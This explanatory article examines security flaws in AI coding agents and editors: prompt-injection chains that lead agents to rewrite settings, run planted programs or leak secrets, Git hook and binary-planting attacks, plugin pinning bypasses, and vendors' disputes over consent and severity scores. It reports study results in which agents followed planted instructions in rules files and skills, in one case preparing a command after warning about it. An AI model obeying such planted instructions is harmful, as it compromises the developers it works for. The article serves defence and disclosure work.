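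In November 2025 Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had released a further one, tracked as CVE-2025-64660, according to a post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page. The Hacker News reports that the second flaw works through a workspace file, which can override the settings of the projects it groups together. A vendor that protects a list of dangerous files must include every one, and VS Code settings can be stored in many places.

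### IDEsaster and the editor underneath

Marzouk had been looking for such gaps across the industry. In December 2025 he published more than 30 flaws that he had found over about six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers, under the name IDEsaster. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie and Cline. He told The Hacker News that every AI IDE he tested was vulnerable to several attack chains that worked across products.

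The number of flaws is larger than the number of ideas behind them. The Hacker News groups ten of the CVE numbers under just three chains, each of which worked in several products:

- The agent edits a setting that holds the path to a helper program, so that the editor starts the attacker's program instead.
- The agent edits a workspace file to override settings, as in the second Copilot flaw.
- The agent reads a secret and then writes a data file that refers to a format description on the attacker's website. The editor fetches the description to check the file, and the secret leaves with the request.

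The last of these never runs a command, so requiring the agent to ask before using the terminal would not stop it. Blocking the agent's own network access would not stop it either, because the editor makes the request. Vendors could require approval for requests to unfamiliar sites, or for the file write that leads to them.

The two chains that run code depend on the agent writing files without approval. According to The Hacker News, the agent could do this by default for files inside the project, so the attacks didn't require a careless user.

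Marzouk argues that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", the attacks they design against. They assume that features are safe because they have existed for years, without considering what an agent could do with them. This fits the evidence well. A setting that names a helper program was a modest risk when only the developer was likely to change it, but a much larger one once an agent that reads web pages could change it too. Kiro was already on Marzouk's list when Kalendarov and colleagues reported the task-file flaw two months later.

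But the claim soon became too strong as a description of every vendor. By 2026, Kalendarov and colleagues contrasted Kiro with VS Code, which by then required explicit approval before its agent could change project configuration. Some vendors may also have considered the risk and decided to leave users to manage it. Anthropic, for example, responded to two of the chains in Claude Code with a security warning.

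### When the agent's routine work is enough

The attacks on Kiro and Copilot work only if the model follows a planted instruction to do something the developer would not want. CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5, is harder to classify because the published accounts describe two different attacks.

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), describes how a prompt-injected agent can write to Git's settings or hooks, which Cursor had not protected properly. Git runs the attacker's command outside the sandbox the next time something triggers it. The attack is similar to the one on Kiro, but uses Git instead of the task feature.

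On 28 April 2026, Novee Security published research on an attack that doesn't require the agent to write anything. According to CSO Online's *Critical Cursor bug could turn routine Git into RCE* (2026), the attacker hides a bare repository, like those Steven described, inside an otherwise normal project and includes a malicious hook in it. The developer clones the project and asks the agent for something general. The agent decides that it needs a Git operation, such as checking out a branch, and Git runs the hook. Assaf Levkovich of Novee argued that Git's behaviour was well known, and that the new element was an agent choosing by itself to run Git in a repository it doesn't control.

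This version probably still needs injection, although CSO Online's account suggests that ordinary work is enough. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* gives a large role to the project's Cursor Rules file, which contains instructions for the agent. That makes sense technically, because Git has to run inside the nested folder, and an agent working at the top of the project has little reason to go there. But the attacker's text only has to ask for a normal Git command in that folder, so a model that refuses harmful requests would have no reason to refuse it.

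Both news reports describe a pre-commit hook that a checkout set off, but Git runs pre-commit hooks when someone makes a commit, and a checkout triggers a different kind. Either the agent also made a commit or the reports mislabelled the hook. In either case, Cursor could defend against the attack by running the agent's Git commands with hooks disabled, keeping them inside the sandbox, or turning on safe.bareRepository.

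Lumia Security describes a clearer case of routine work, in Cursor's code review feature. A developer gives the agent a link to a pull request, which is a proposed change that anyone can submit to a public project. Cursor checks out the proposed branch on the developer's machine before starting the review. Lumia found that this let an attacker run commands through Cursor's hooks in both of the feature's review modes. The attack appears to require nothing from the developer beyond the review request, and maintainers are supposed to review a stranger's code before accepting it. Cursor could have avoided the problem by reading the proposed changes as text without placing them in the working folder, or by ignoring any hooks that come with the branch under review.

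### Plugin4Shell: trusted plugins with unchecked contents

Attackers can also reach an agent through plugins the developer installed on purpose. These can include MCP servers, hooks and skills (files of instructions for the model). Red Hat (2026) warned in August that malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill could direct the model to read sensitive files or make network requests, and that there is no automated defense against this. It also warned that anyone who reinstalls a plugin with no fixed version gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

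The usual remedy is pinning, in which a plugin marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git computes for each saved state of a project. The agent should then install only that version. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that pinning did not work as intended in four major tools: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

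The tools asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that the code they received matched it, according to Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026). Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned commit, and the tool would fetch the branch's code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. If automatic updates were on, the tool fetched the new code without the user clicking anything.

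The attacker must control the repository of a plugin that the victim has already installed. Most strangers can't do this, but a maintainer who turns malicious or a thief who takes over a maintainer's account can, and pinning is meant to guard against both. AIR points out that no marketplace can fix the flaw, because the download happens in the tool. The tool is missing a small step after the download, which is to compare the commit hash of the installed code with the recorded one.

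*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists which tools had been fixed as of 21 September, four days after publication. Claude Code had been fixed since version 2.1.179 and Codex since 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because it had been discontinued.

The model plays no part in the swap itself and becomes involved only if the new version of the plugin attacks through instructions in a skill. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm Snyk of 3,984 skills from the largest public registries, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

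### How often agents follow planted instructions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of these attacks in *Your AI, My Shell*. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 planted instructions covering 70 attack techniques in 11 categories, based on a public library of commands that security teams use to test their defences. They rewrote each command's description to remove words such as "steal" and placed it in a coding rules file, a document of style and design guidelines that developers often download from strangers. Then they gave the agent the ordinary job of refactoring a real project (reorganising its code) according to the rules.

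Both editors ran with automatic approval of all commands, so the study measures how the agent behaves when no person is checking. With Cursor choosing the model itself, the attacks succeeded in 67% to 84% of runs, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Editor chooses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
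| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) | 83.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% | Not available |

Of the two named models, Gemini was the more vulnerable in Cursor and the less vulnerable in Copilot. The attack success rate therefore depends on the combination of model and editor, and a model's score in one tool is a poor guide to how it will behave in another. The study doesn't show what causes the difference.

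The automatic scoring was lenient and could count a run as a success if the agent's command shared only a fifth of its parts with the expected one. But two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand and found that the scoring was right 99.1% of the time, and that the agent had fully carried out the malicious action in 89.6% of the successes. Many of the actions were mild, which is a better reason for caution. Instructions to gather information about the system succeeded 91% of the time, but some of these only asked for things that an agent might look up anyway, such as a list of environment variables. Instructions to send data out succeeded 56% of the time, but there were only nine of them.

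Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the instructions and found little effect from telling the agent to follow the rules file, as the default request did, although this seems to favour the attack. Other requests, including some that never mentioned the rules, gave 18 or 19 successes out of 20, compared with 15 for the default. How the attacker phrased the instruction mattered far more. Between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded with a heading that presented the step as compulsory, and at most one did without it. An average success rate therefore depends on the wording tested as much as on the model, and a real attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

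Blocking the terminal was not enough either, because the agent could still write the command into the project's source code. When the researchers had it do so in another 314 tests, the resulting file contained the malicious pattern in 88.2% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the command ran, but developers routinely run their own code, and few would read every line first.

These results are for models from the first half of 2025, and Liu and colleagues' 2026 article repeats them. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports a newer measurement by Yang and colleagues, dated 5 August 2026. They tested 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time in Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time in Qwen Code. The number of files is exactly nine times 314, and both studies cover 11 categories from the same catalogue of attacks,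 so the new files may derive from the old instructions. The studies used different tools and a different type of file, so the higher rate in Gemini CLI doesn't show that models have become easier to fool, but some widely used agents still followed planted instructions most of the time in mid-2026. The newer figures don't cover Claude Code or Codex.

### Would better models refuse?

This problem may be temporary, because models may learn to recognise planted instructions and ignore them. There were already some signs of this in 2025. When Copilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro in Liu and colleagues' test, the agent ran only commands that suited the developer's real request in 45% of runs. Embrace The Red found that models often refused instructions written in invisible characters.

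However, a model can recognise a risk and still go ahead. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Gemini in Cursor warned that a change to the system's login configuration was sensitive, asked the user to review the commands, and then prepared the command anyway. With automatic approval on, nobody would have reviewed it. The Stack reported that GitHub's Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the hardest to trick of the models he tried, but could still trick it reliably. He expected that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations from the user, but not yet.

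Suppose that a future model never follows a planted instruction to do harm. It would stop some of these attacks and leave others untouched.

| Attack | Would perfect refusal stop it? | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's task file | Yes | Approval for writes to files that the editor runs |
| Copilot's approval setting | Yes | Keeping the setting where the agent can't write |
| Cursor CLI's planted program | Yes, if the agent has to create the file | Looking for helper programs only in trusted locations |
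| Cursor and Git, as in the official record | Yes | Protecting Git's settings and hooks from the agent |
| Cursor and Git, as Novee describes it | Probably not, since the agent only runs a normal Git command | Running Git with hooks disabled |
| Cursor's code review | Probably not, since the developer asked for the review | Ignoring hooks from the branch under review |
| Plugin4Shell | Only if the new plugin relies on instructions to the model | Checking the installed code against the pinned hash |
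| A planted git.exe, or GitSpawn | No | Starting Git safely |

For the last row, *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Manifold's explanation that the GitSpawn flaws are "not in the model", so a model has nothing to refuse.

Better models could also make a successful attack worse. Liu and colleagues watched an agent search for cloud credentials on an attacker's behalf. It started with the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders without further instructions. An attacker who can rely on an agent to do this doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is organised.

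Even a very capable model would have trouble judging some requests, because the same action can be legitimate or malicious. Projects often contain notes on how to set up their build, and a developer may want the agent to follow them and write a task file. An attacker can write a note requesting the same file in the same words, with a command that looks like part of the build. The model would have to work out who wrote the note and what the command will do, perhaps by inspecting a script that the attacker can change later. Kiro avoids this problem by requiring the developer's approval in both cases.

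## Judging whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, and how severe

A researcher who finds that a coding tool runs a stranger's program still has to convince the vendor that this is a vulnerability. They may disagree about who is responsible for the behaviour, but they seldom dispute the facts. For example, HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's git.exe finding, and Cursor has not denied that its editor ran the file.

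FIRST (2019), the non-profit that owns the standard system for scoring vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its user guide as a flaw in a component's behaviour that someone can exploit to cause harm. To exploit a component is to manipulate it "in an unintended or unexpected way". Cursor's developers presumably never intended their editor to run a stranger's git.exe, so that case fits easily. The definition is harder to apply to Claude Code, because Anthropic does intend it to start a project's MCP servers once the user trusts the folder. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the user expected.

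### The case that the user chose the repository

In its July 2026 reply to Mindgard, Cursor said that it works under a shared responsibility model, in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring into their environment, and Cursor provides controls for managing the risk. It said that a flaw that depends on malicious material already being in the environment generally falls outside its bounty programme. Cursor also called the practical risk limited, because the attack works only on Windows and needs a file with a specific name at the top level of the project.

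There is a good argument for this. People mostly download code to run it, and a developer who installs a malicious project's packages or runs its tests will lose control of the machine whichever editor they use. If vendors had to treat every such outcome as a flaw in their own product, the only complete fix would be a tool that never runs code. At some point users have to accept the risk, and choosing a repository is at least a decision they know they are making.

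Anthropic places that point more exactly, at the user's acceptance of the trust prompt. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa AI reported the TrustFall finding, that Claude Code starts a project's servers once the user accepts this prompt. Anthropic answered that accepting it is consent to the project's entire configuration. Code therefore breaks the security boundary if it runs before the user accepts, but not if it runs afterwards, which is how Anthropic distinguished the earlier flaw CVE-2025-59536. Researchers can apply this rule before they file a report, which makes it more useful than Cursor's. Under Anthropic's rule, Cursor running a git.exe with no prompt at all would be a vulnerability.

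OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing the report by Kalendarov and colleagues about the Codex desktop app. It said that an attacker who can replace git.exe remotely already has access to the system. That would be right about the installed copy of Git, which normally sits in a protected folder. But the researchers had described a new file in the project folder, which anyone who publishes a repository can supply. FIRST's guidance for such arguments is to compare what the attacker could do before and after the attack and count only the increase. Here, the attacker goes from being able to put a file where a developer may download it to being able to run programs as that developer.

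### The case that opening is not running

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts the principle of shared responsibility. Cloud providers rely on it, and it works there because each side knows its duties and customers get a real chance to decide what to trust. Mindgard objects that Cursor's users got no such chance. Developers open unfamiliar repositories to review a proposed change, look into a bug report or assess a library, often to find out whether the code deserves trust. If opening the folder runs the code, they find out too late. This is a strong reply because it accepts Cursor's premise that users decide what to trust, and points out that the editor acted before they could decide.

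Mindgard also argues that for decades developers have expected to be able to open a repository without running its code. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes looking at code before running it as an old and reasonable convention. This seems a fair description of what developers assume, but their tools have not always worked that way. VS Code loaded linters from project folders until 2021, and some shell prompts ran commands from a repository's Git configuration.

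The record of earlier flaws is better evidence. Maintainers of Git tools have repeatedly accepted that running a program from the repository by mistake was their problem to fix:

- Git GUI on Windows could run a repository's aspell.exe, named after a spelling checker. The description that Rapid7 (2023) carries objects that the file ran without the user having "a chance to inspect it first".
- gitk, a viewer for a project's history, could run programs from the folder it was showing. OSV's *CVE-2023-23618* (2023) notes that an attacker would need some social engineering, but Git for Windows still issued a patch.
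- GitPython, a library that lets Python programs use Git, could pick up a planted git.exe, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-40590* (2023). The first fix was incomplete, and Intruder lists a second flaw for the cases it missed.

Git Credential Manager Core had the same weakness in 2020, and Mindgard also cites Git LFS, an extension for large files. A CVE record alone doesn't prove much in a dispute like this, because an outside body can issue one over the vendor's objection, as VulnCheck effectively did for Cursor. These precedents are stronger evidence because the maintainers changed the software.

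Cursor's earlier fixes are even harder to reconcile with its statement. By July 2026 it had fixed CVE-2025-64109, in which a file in the repository started an attacker's server, CVE-2026-26268, which involved Git hooks, and a flaw in how its editor followed links inside a project. All three attacks can start with a malicious repository that the customer chose to open. The word "generally" in Cursor's statement allows exceptions, but Cursor did not explain why those flaws qualified and the git.exe behaviour didn't.

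Mindgard also objects that Workspace Trust, the control Cursor recommended, doesn't protect people who use the AI features, because they must trust the folder before they can use those features, and the planted file could then run.

### Four verdicts on the same weakness

Kalendarov and colleagues reported binary planting to four vendors in early 2026, which allows a comparison, though only a rough one because the details differed between tools. The table shows the position in June 2026, when they published.

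| Tool | Vendor's verdict | Reason or comment | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Accepted, with a bounty, then downgraded to low severity | The behaviour "may not be changed immediately" | None promised |
| Gemini CLI | Accepted as valid after a long exchange | None published | None released |
| Codex desktop app | Not Applicable | Anyone who can replace git.exe already has access | None |
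| Cursor CLI | Informative | Findings that need a malicious program "lack an attack vector" | None |

On a bounty platform, closing a report as "Not Applicable" means that it doesn't describe a valid issue, and closing it as "Informative" means that it may be useful but needs no action.

Cursor's reason is the weakest of these. The report had included an attack vector, the agent's own writing tool, which could plant the program. Kalendarov and colleagues say the closure did not address this and nobody answered their rebuttal. An ordinary clone could also deliver the program.

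Amazon fixed the task-file flaw in Kiro, which was found in the same research, but The Hacker News pointed out that none of the binary-planting reports had led to a fix by then. Amazon's response is evidence that it handled one report well, but it is weak evidence of how Amazon would have judged a planted git.exe.

### What consent requires

Both sides appeal to consent, so it matters what a user must know for a "yes" to count as consent. Three published cases show different ways a prompt can fail to obtain meaningful consent.

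The user should be able to tell what is about to run. In the TrustFall research of May 2026, Utevsky compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents, all of which start a project's MCP servers when the user accepts. Gemini CLI warned about the servers and listed them by name. Cursor CLI warned about them but didn't list them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. "Yes" was the default in all four, so pressing Enter was enough to start the servers.

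Anthropic told users in Claude Code's prompt that the tool would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server can read the user's files anywhere on the machine, so even a careful reader would have underestimated what they were agreeing to. Users get a much clearer warning if a project tries to switch off Claude Code's permission prompts. They see a second dialog, in red, with "No, exit" as the default. They see no such dialog when a project approves its own MCP servers.

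Anthropic explained that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red dialog is an additional layer of defence. Utevsky disputes only whether users who accept the trust prompt are well enough informed, not Anthropic's right to draw its boundary there. Utevsky has the better case on that question. Gemini CLI comes closest to informing users well enough, but an attacker can call a malicious server "linter", so users would also need to see the command that starts the server.

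Automated builds have no prompt to assess. Claude Code's official GitHub Action runs without a person present and still starts the project's servers. Anthropic could say that whoever set up the build consented to this, but that person may not have foreseen that a stranger could choose which program starts by proposing a change.

A prompt can also be specific and still name the wrong thing. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described how six AI coding assistants handled symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. When a program writes to a link, the change normally goes to the file it points to. A malicious repository could contain a link that looked like a project settings file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, along with a README asking the agent to edit the supposed settings file. The developer only had to ask the agent to set up the project.

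| Assistant | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit the harmless-looking file | Rejected as outside its threat model |
| Cursor | A proposed change to the harmless-looking file | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request showing the link's path, not the real one | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the agent had written the file | Fixed (CVE-2026-12958) |
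| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the agent had written the file | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, no fix announced |

In the last three, the agent wrote to the file before the developer could approve anything, so the prompt's wording made no difference and the test concerns only the first three. Claude Code is the most striking of these, because the model's reasoning identified where the link led, but the prompt showed only the link's name.

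Anthropic replied that the user had consented twice, first by trusting the directory and then by approving the edit. Wiz answered that nobody can make a meaningful decision from inaccurate information. The second consent seems invalid, because the user agreed to change one file and the agent changed another. The tool's design also implies that trusting a directory doesn't permit every edit, since each edit still requires approval.

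Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, describes the underlying question as whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive workspace or leave that to their judgement. For this flaw, a tool can do both by checking where a link leads, showing the user the real location and letting them decide.

Claude Code now does this. Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 as part of its own security work, nine days before Wiz's report arrived. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Either the first warning did not cover Wiz's case or one of the two accounts is mistaken about the version.

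Approval can also go out of date. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, described a flaw in Cursor that they named MCPoison. Cursor prompted the user to approve each MCP server once, but tied the approval only to the server's name. Someone with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later change the command under the same name. Cursor then ran the new command without a new prompt every time the colleague opened the project.

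Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, thirteen days after receiving the report, although a vendor could object that an attacker with write access to a team's repository has many other options, such as changing the build script. Any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now brings the prompt back. Users therefore see more prompts and get more used to clicking through them. The fix may also miss an attacker who leaves an approved command alone and changes the script it starts, since the published description covers only the configuration.

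Execution before consent fails on all of these points. With the default settings, Cursor showed no prompt when someone opened a project, so the user could not learn what would run or which git.exe it would be, and had given no approval that could later go out of date. The vendors' argument that users consented has some merit for TrustFall, where the user pressed a key and the dispute is about what that keypress meant. To make the same argument about git.exe, Cursor has to treat opening a folder as consent to everything in it.

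### Scoring the git.exe flaw

Vendors and customers use severity scores to decide what to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. VulnCheck gave the git.exe flaw, CVE-2026-63093, a score of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. FIRST publishes the formula and the numerical value of each judgement, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

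| Judgement | VulnCheck's choice | Number | What it means here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The attack works reliably |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The attacker needs no account on the machine |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 | Somebody has to open the project |
| Scope | Unchanged | Selects the formula | The harm stays within what the user's account controls |
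| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for each | 0.56 each | The program can read, alter or destroy whatever the user can |

The calculation has four steps.

1. Combine the three kinds of harm: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. Multiply by 6.42, the constant for unchanged scope. This gives an impact of 5.87.
3. Work out how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84.
4. Add the two results to get 8.71, then round up to the next tenth, which gives 8.8.

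A copy of the MITRE record lists the two parts as 5.9 and 2.8, which agrees with this. Cursor's "narrow preconditions" hardly affect the score. FIRST tells scorers to assume a vulnerable configuration, so they don't lower the score on the grounds that Macs are safe. Attack complexity covers only conditions beyond the attacker's control, so the file's name and location don't add to it, because the attacker chooses both.

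VulnCheck describes git.exe as running "without any user interaction", yet the score beside that description lists interaction as required. The two don't conflict, because the description covers what happens once the project is open, when the developer doesn't have to click anything. Under CVSS 3.1, interaction is required if anyone other than the attacker must take some action before the attack can succeed, and opening the folder is an action. A rating of "None" is for flaws that an attacker can exploit at will, for example by sending data to a server that is already running.

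Changing the two debatable judgements gives these results:

| Attack vector | User interaction | Ease of attack | Score | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Required | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Network | None | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Local | Required | 1.83 | 7.8 | High |
| Local | None | 2.52 | 8.4 | High |

Scoring this flaw 9.8 because it is "zero-click" would go against FIRST's definition of user interaction. The scores for GitPython and gitk are based on user interaction being required, as is the score for the credential helper in Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-16362 · Microsoft · Git Credential Manager* (2020).

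The case for 7.8 is much better. FIRST's user guide says that a flaw should count as local if the victim has to download malicious content and a separate program then mishandles it. Its example is a browser that saves a malicious document, which an office program then opens. Cursor opening a repository that Git downloaded is very similar. GitPython's planted git.exe flaw got 7.8 on this basis. "Network" would be defensible if Cursor's editor had fetched the repository itself, since FIRST allows that rating when the vulnerable component also receives the malicious data. But the flaw doesn't depend on that, and a folder from a USB stick would work just as well.

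Tripwire complained that FIRST's guidance for the previous version of CVSS contradicted itself about when to use the network value. Scorers also disagree about scope. OSV lists the gitk flaw at 8.6, with scope changed, whereas INCIBE's *CVE-2023-23618* (2023) lists it at 7.8. FIRST's guide treats a malicious PDF that compromises a user's other files as unchanged scope, which supports VulnCheck's choice for Cursor. The credential helper's flaw is rated only 7.3, partly because its scorer assumed a harder attack by someone with high privileges. All these scores are in the "high" band, so a team that sorts its work by band would give the flaws the same priority.

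Sophos explains that CVSS 4.0 divides required user interaction into passive, meaning ordinary use of the product, and active, meaning a deliberate step such as dismissing a warning. VulnCheck chose passive for the Cursor flaw and scored it 8.7. The distinction matters for the argument about consent because version 3.1 gives the same value whether a user opens a folder or accepts a trust prompt. Under version 4.0, TrustFall would probably count as active.

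The formula also makes GitHub's "low" rating for Copilot CLI hard to understand. A flaw that causes full loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores at least 6.0, even if its scope is unchanged and every other metric has its mildest value, including a requirement that the attacker have physical access to the machine. The low band ends at 3.9. GitHub must therefore have judged the harm to be less than total or used another scale, perhaps one that includes the likelihood of an attack.

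It is reasonable to consider how likely an attack is, but CVSS base scores leave this out, and FIRST warns against using them alone to assess risk. An optional adjustment accounts for whether a demonstration or a fix exists. For the git.exe flaw, it would have given 8.3 in July 2026, when there was a public demonstration and no fix, and 7.9 after Cursor's repair in August. This small drop is a poor guide for users who have installed the update, because they are no longer exposed to the flaw. In the CVE record, the US agency CISA separately judges that the technical impact is total and that attackers cannot readily automate the attack. The second judgement makes sense because each victim still has to open a repository.

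### Bounty scope and the duty to fix

A vendor may have good reasons to exclude malicious repositories from its bounty programme, since researchers could produce reports about them in bulk by trying one project file after another. Mindgard accepts that vendors may set these limits, but it objects that a ruling about payment doesn't establish whether customers are safe, and Cursor's July statement was mostly such a ruling. The Hacker News noted that Cursor did not name a release with a fix in the statement or say that the behaviour would change.

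A vendor's decision to pay for a report often doesn't match its decision to fix the flaw. GitHub paid for the Copilot CLI report but did not promise a fix. Cursor ruled Mindgard's report out of scope, then fixed the flaw in version 3.13.25. Cursor handled Manifold Security's report about its command-line agent in much the same way.

Cursor's August update did not withdraw the ruling on scope, so the company may still think the flaw was the customer's responsibility. But customers can open the same repositories as before the repair, and hardly anyone wants a project to supply its own git.exe. When a vendor can remove a danger with so little disruption to its users, its duty to do so probably should not depend on the terms of a bounty programme.

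TrustFall is a harder case, because some teams rely on shared project settings to start their MCP servers. Utevsky proposes that each developer enable this once in their personal settings, outside the repository, and approve every new server separately. This would be somewhat less convenient for teams, and Anthropic can reasonably weigh that against the risk. Restoring the old warning that a project's MCP file can execute code would inconvenience them much less.

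## Reporting the flaw and getting it through triage

Someone who finds a flaw has to get the report to someone who can fix it. Mindgard reported the git.exe flaw to Cursor on the day it found it. A month later, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard then waited almost six months without an answer from Cursor before publishing the flaw.

### Finding someone to tell

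Many companies name their security contact in security.txt, a small file at a standard place on their website. A finder can also check the company's security page, past advisories and bounty programme. Mindgard got Cursor's reporting address from its security.txt. But Ismael, posting in *Where do I report a vulnerability?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, could find neither an email address nor a bounty programme, and a second person asked the same question. The only answer pointed them to the project's GitHub page, which is a poor place for the details of an unfixed flaw if posts there are public. Cursor has since listed a reporting address on its security page and promised to acknowledge reports within five business days.

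A finder who gets no reply can publicly ask for a contact without describing the flaw. Mindgard did this on LinkedIn after a month of silence, and Cursor's chief information security officer (CISO) answered two days later.

### What to put in the report

In *Raising the bar*, a post about its bounty programme, GitHub asks finders for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It considers a report incomplete if the report says that something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does.

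Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used data-transfer program and library curl, gives similar advice on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. His project has handled more than a thousand vulnerability reports. He wants a report's first paragraph to be a brief explanation written by a human, because a finder who can't write one probably doesn't understand the flaw well enough yet. He also asks for a script that reproduces the problem, the earliest affected version and, if possible, a patch. Someone reporting a flaw in a closed-source product like Cursor can't easily write a patch, but can suggest a fix, such as starting Git by its full path.

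The demonstration should be harmless and easy to recognise. Mindgard's renamed Calculator was a good choice because every triager knows what it looks like and can run it safely.

A report on the git.exe flaw could contain the following, all of it taken from what Mindgard and Cursor later published.

| Item | For the git.exe flaw |
|---|---|
| Summary | Opening a folder in Cursor on Windows starts a program supplied by that folder |
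| Version tested | 3.2.16 on Windows, on 30 April 2026 |
| What the attacker needs | A repository with a file named git.exe at its top level |
| What the victim does | Opens the folder, and nothing else |
| Timing relative to the trust prompt | No prompt appears with the default settings; untested with Workspace Trust on |
| Evidence | A process log in which Cursor starts the file, and a screenshot of the Calculator windows |
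| Effect | The program runs with the developer's permissions |

A report needs the most care in showing when the code runs. When Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line agent ran a repository's set-up commands too early, it included a test repository and a screen recording. Cursor changed the agent and then closed the report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of its two reasons for closing it was that Manifold had not demonstrated a bypass of Workspace Trust. A finder can prepare for this objection by repeating the demonstration with the trust feature off, with it on and the prompt refused, and with it on and the prompt accepted, a comparison that Mindgard did not publish.

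It also helps to list each of the victim's actions and say which steps the tool performs by itself. Lumia Security reported the flaw in Cursor's code review, where the editor checks out a stranger's proposed branch. Cursor's programme closed the report as informational and out of scope. Lumia thinks the triager wrongly assumed that the victim had to clone the repository by hand. Lumia's attempts to explain did not change the result.

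An acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, so the finder should also ask whether the triager reproduced the flaw, whether the vendor's own staff have the details, and who will decide on a fix and by when. Mindgard eventually learned all of this except the last part.

### What each route costs the finder

Emailing the vendor is quick and usually commits the finder to nothing. But no third party can see whether the vendor has answered, and either side can easily lose track of the email.

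A bounty platform gives the report a number, a triager and a dated record. In return, the finder accepts the platform's conditions. HackerOne, for example, now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to bounty programmes (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). GitHub warns that it will close reports in its excluded categories as Not Applicable, which may lower the finder's standing on HackerOne. A researcher who suspects that a vendor excludes malicious repositories therefore takes a small risk by reporting a flaw that involves one, even if the flaw is real.

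The money may not make up for this. GitHub gives branded merchandise instead of cash for minor findings that lead to a fix. A planted git.exe is a familiar kind of bug, and HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects such bugs to pay less as automated tools find more of them (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

Private programmes, which accept only invited researchers, can also restrict what a finder may publish. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, sets out a condition of this kind on a public page, *Security* (2026). It promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and asks finders not to disclose a flaw publicly until the company has resolved it. This is reasonable if the vendor acts, but if the vendor never fixes the flaw, a finder who has agreed to the condition has no date on which they may publish. It helps to read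 the terms before accepting an invitation, and to ask for a deadline if they don't contain one. Cursor's programme was private when Mindgard joined it, but this did not in the end keep Mindgard silent. Mindgard told HackerOne of its plan to publish six weeks ahead and received guidance on disclosure.

Some open-source projects take reports in public. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Starting with a public report would be a bad idea for a flaw like the git.exe one, because anyone could exploit it after reading one sentence about it.

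Bringing in a coordinator such as CERT/CC makes sense once a vendor has missed its own deadline and a second channel has also failed. Binary planting would have justified one from the start, since Kalendarov and colleagues had to report it to four vendors. Using a coordinator takes time, gives the finder less control over the publication date, and means one more organisation learns the details. A coordinator can't compel a vendor to fix anything, but it may know whom to call, and a vendor may find it harder to ignore than the finder.

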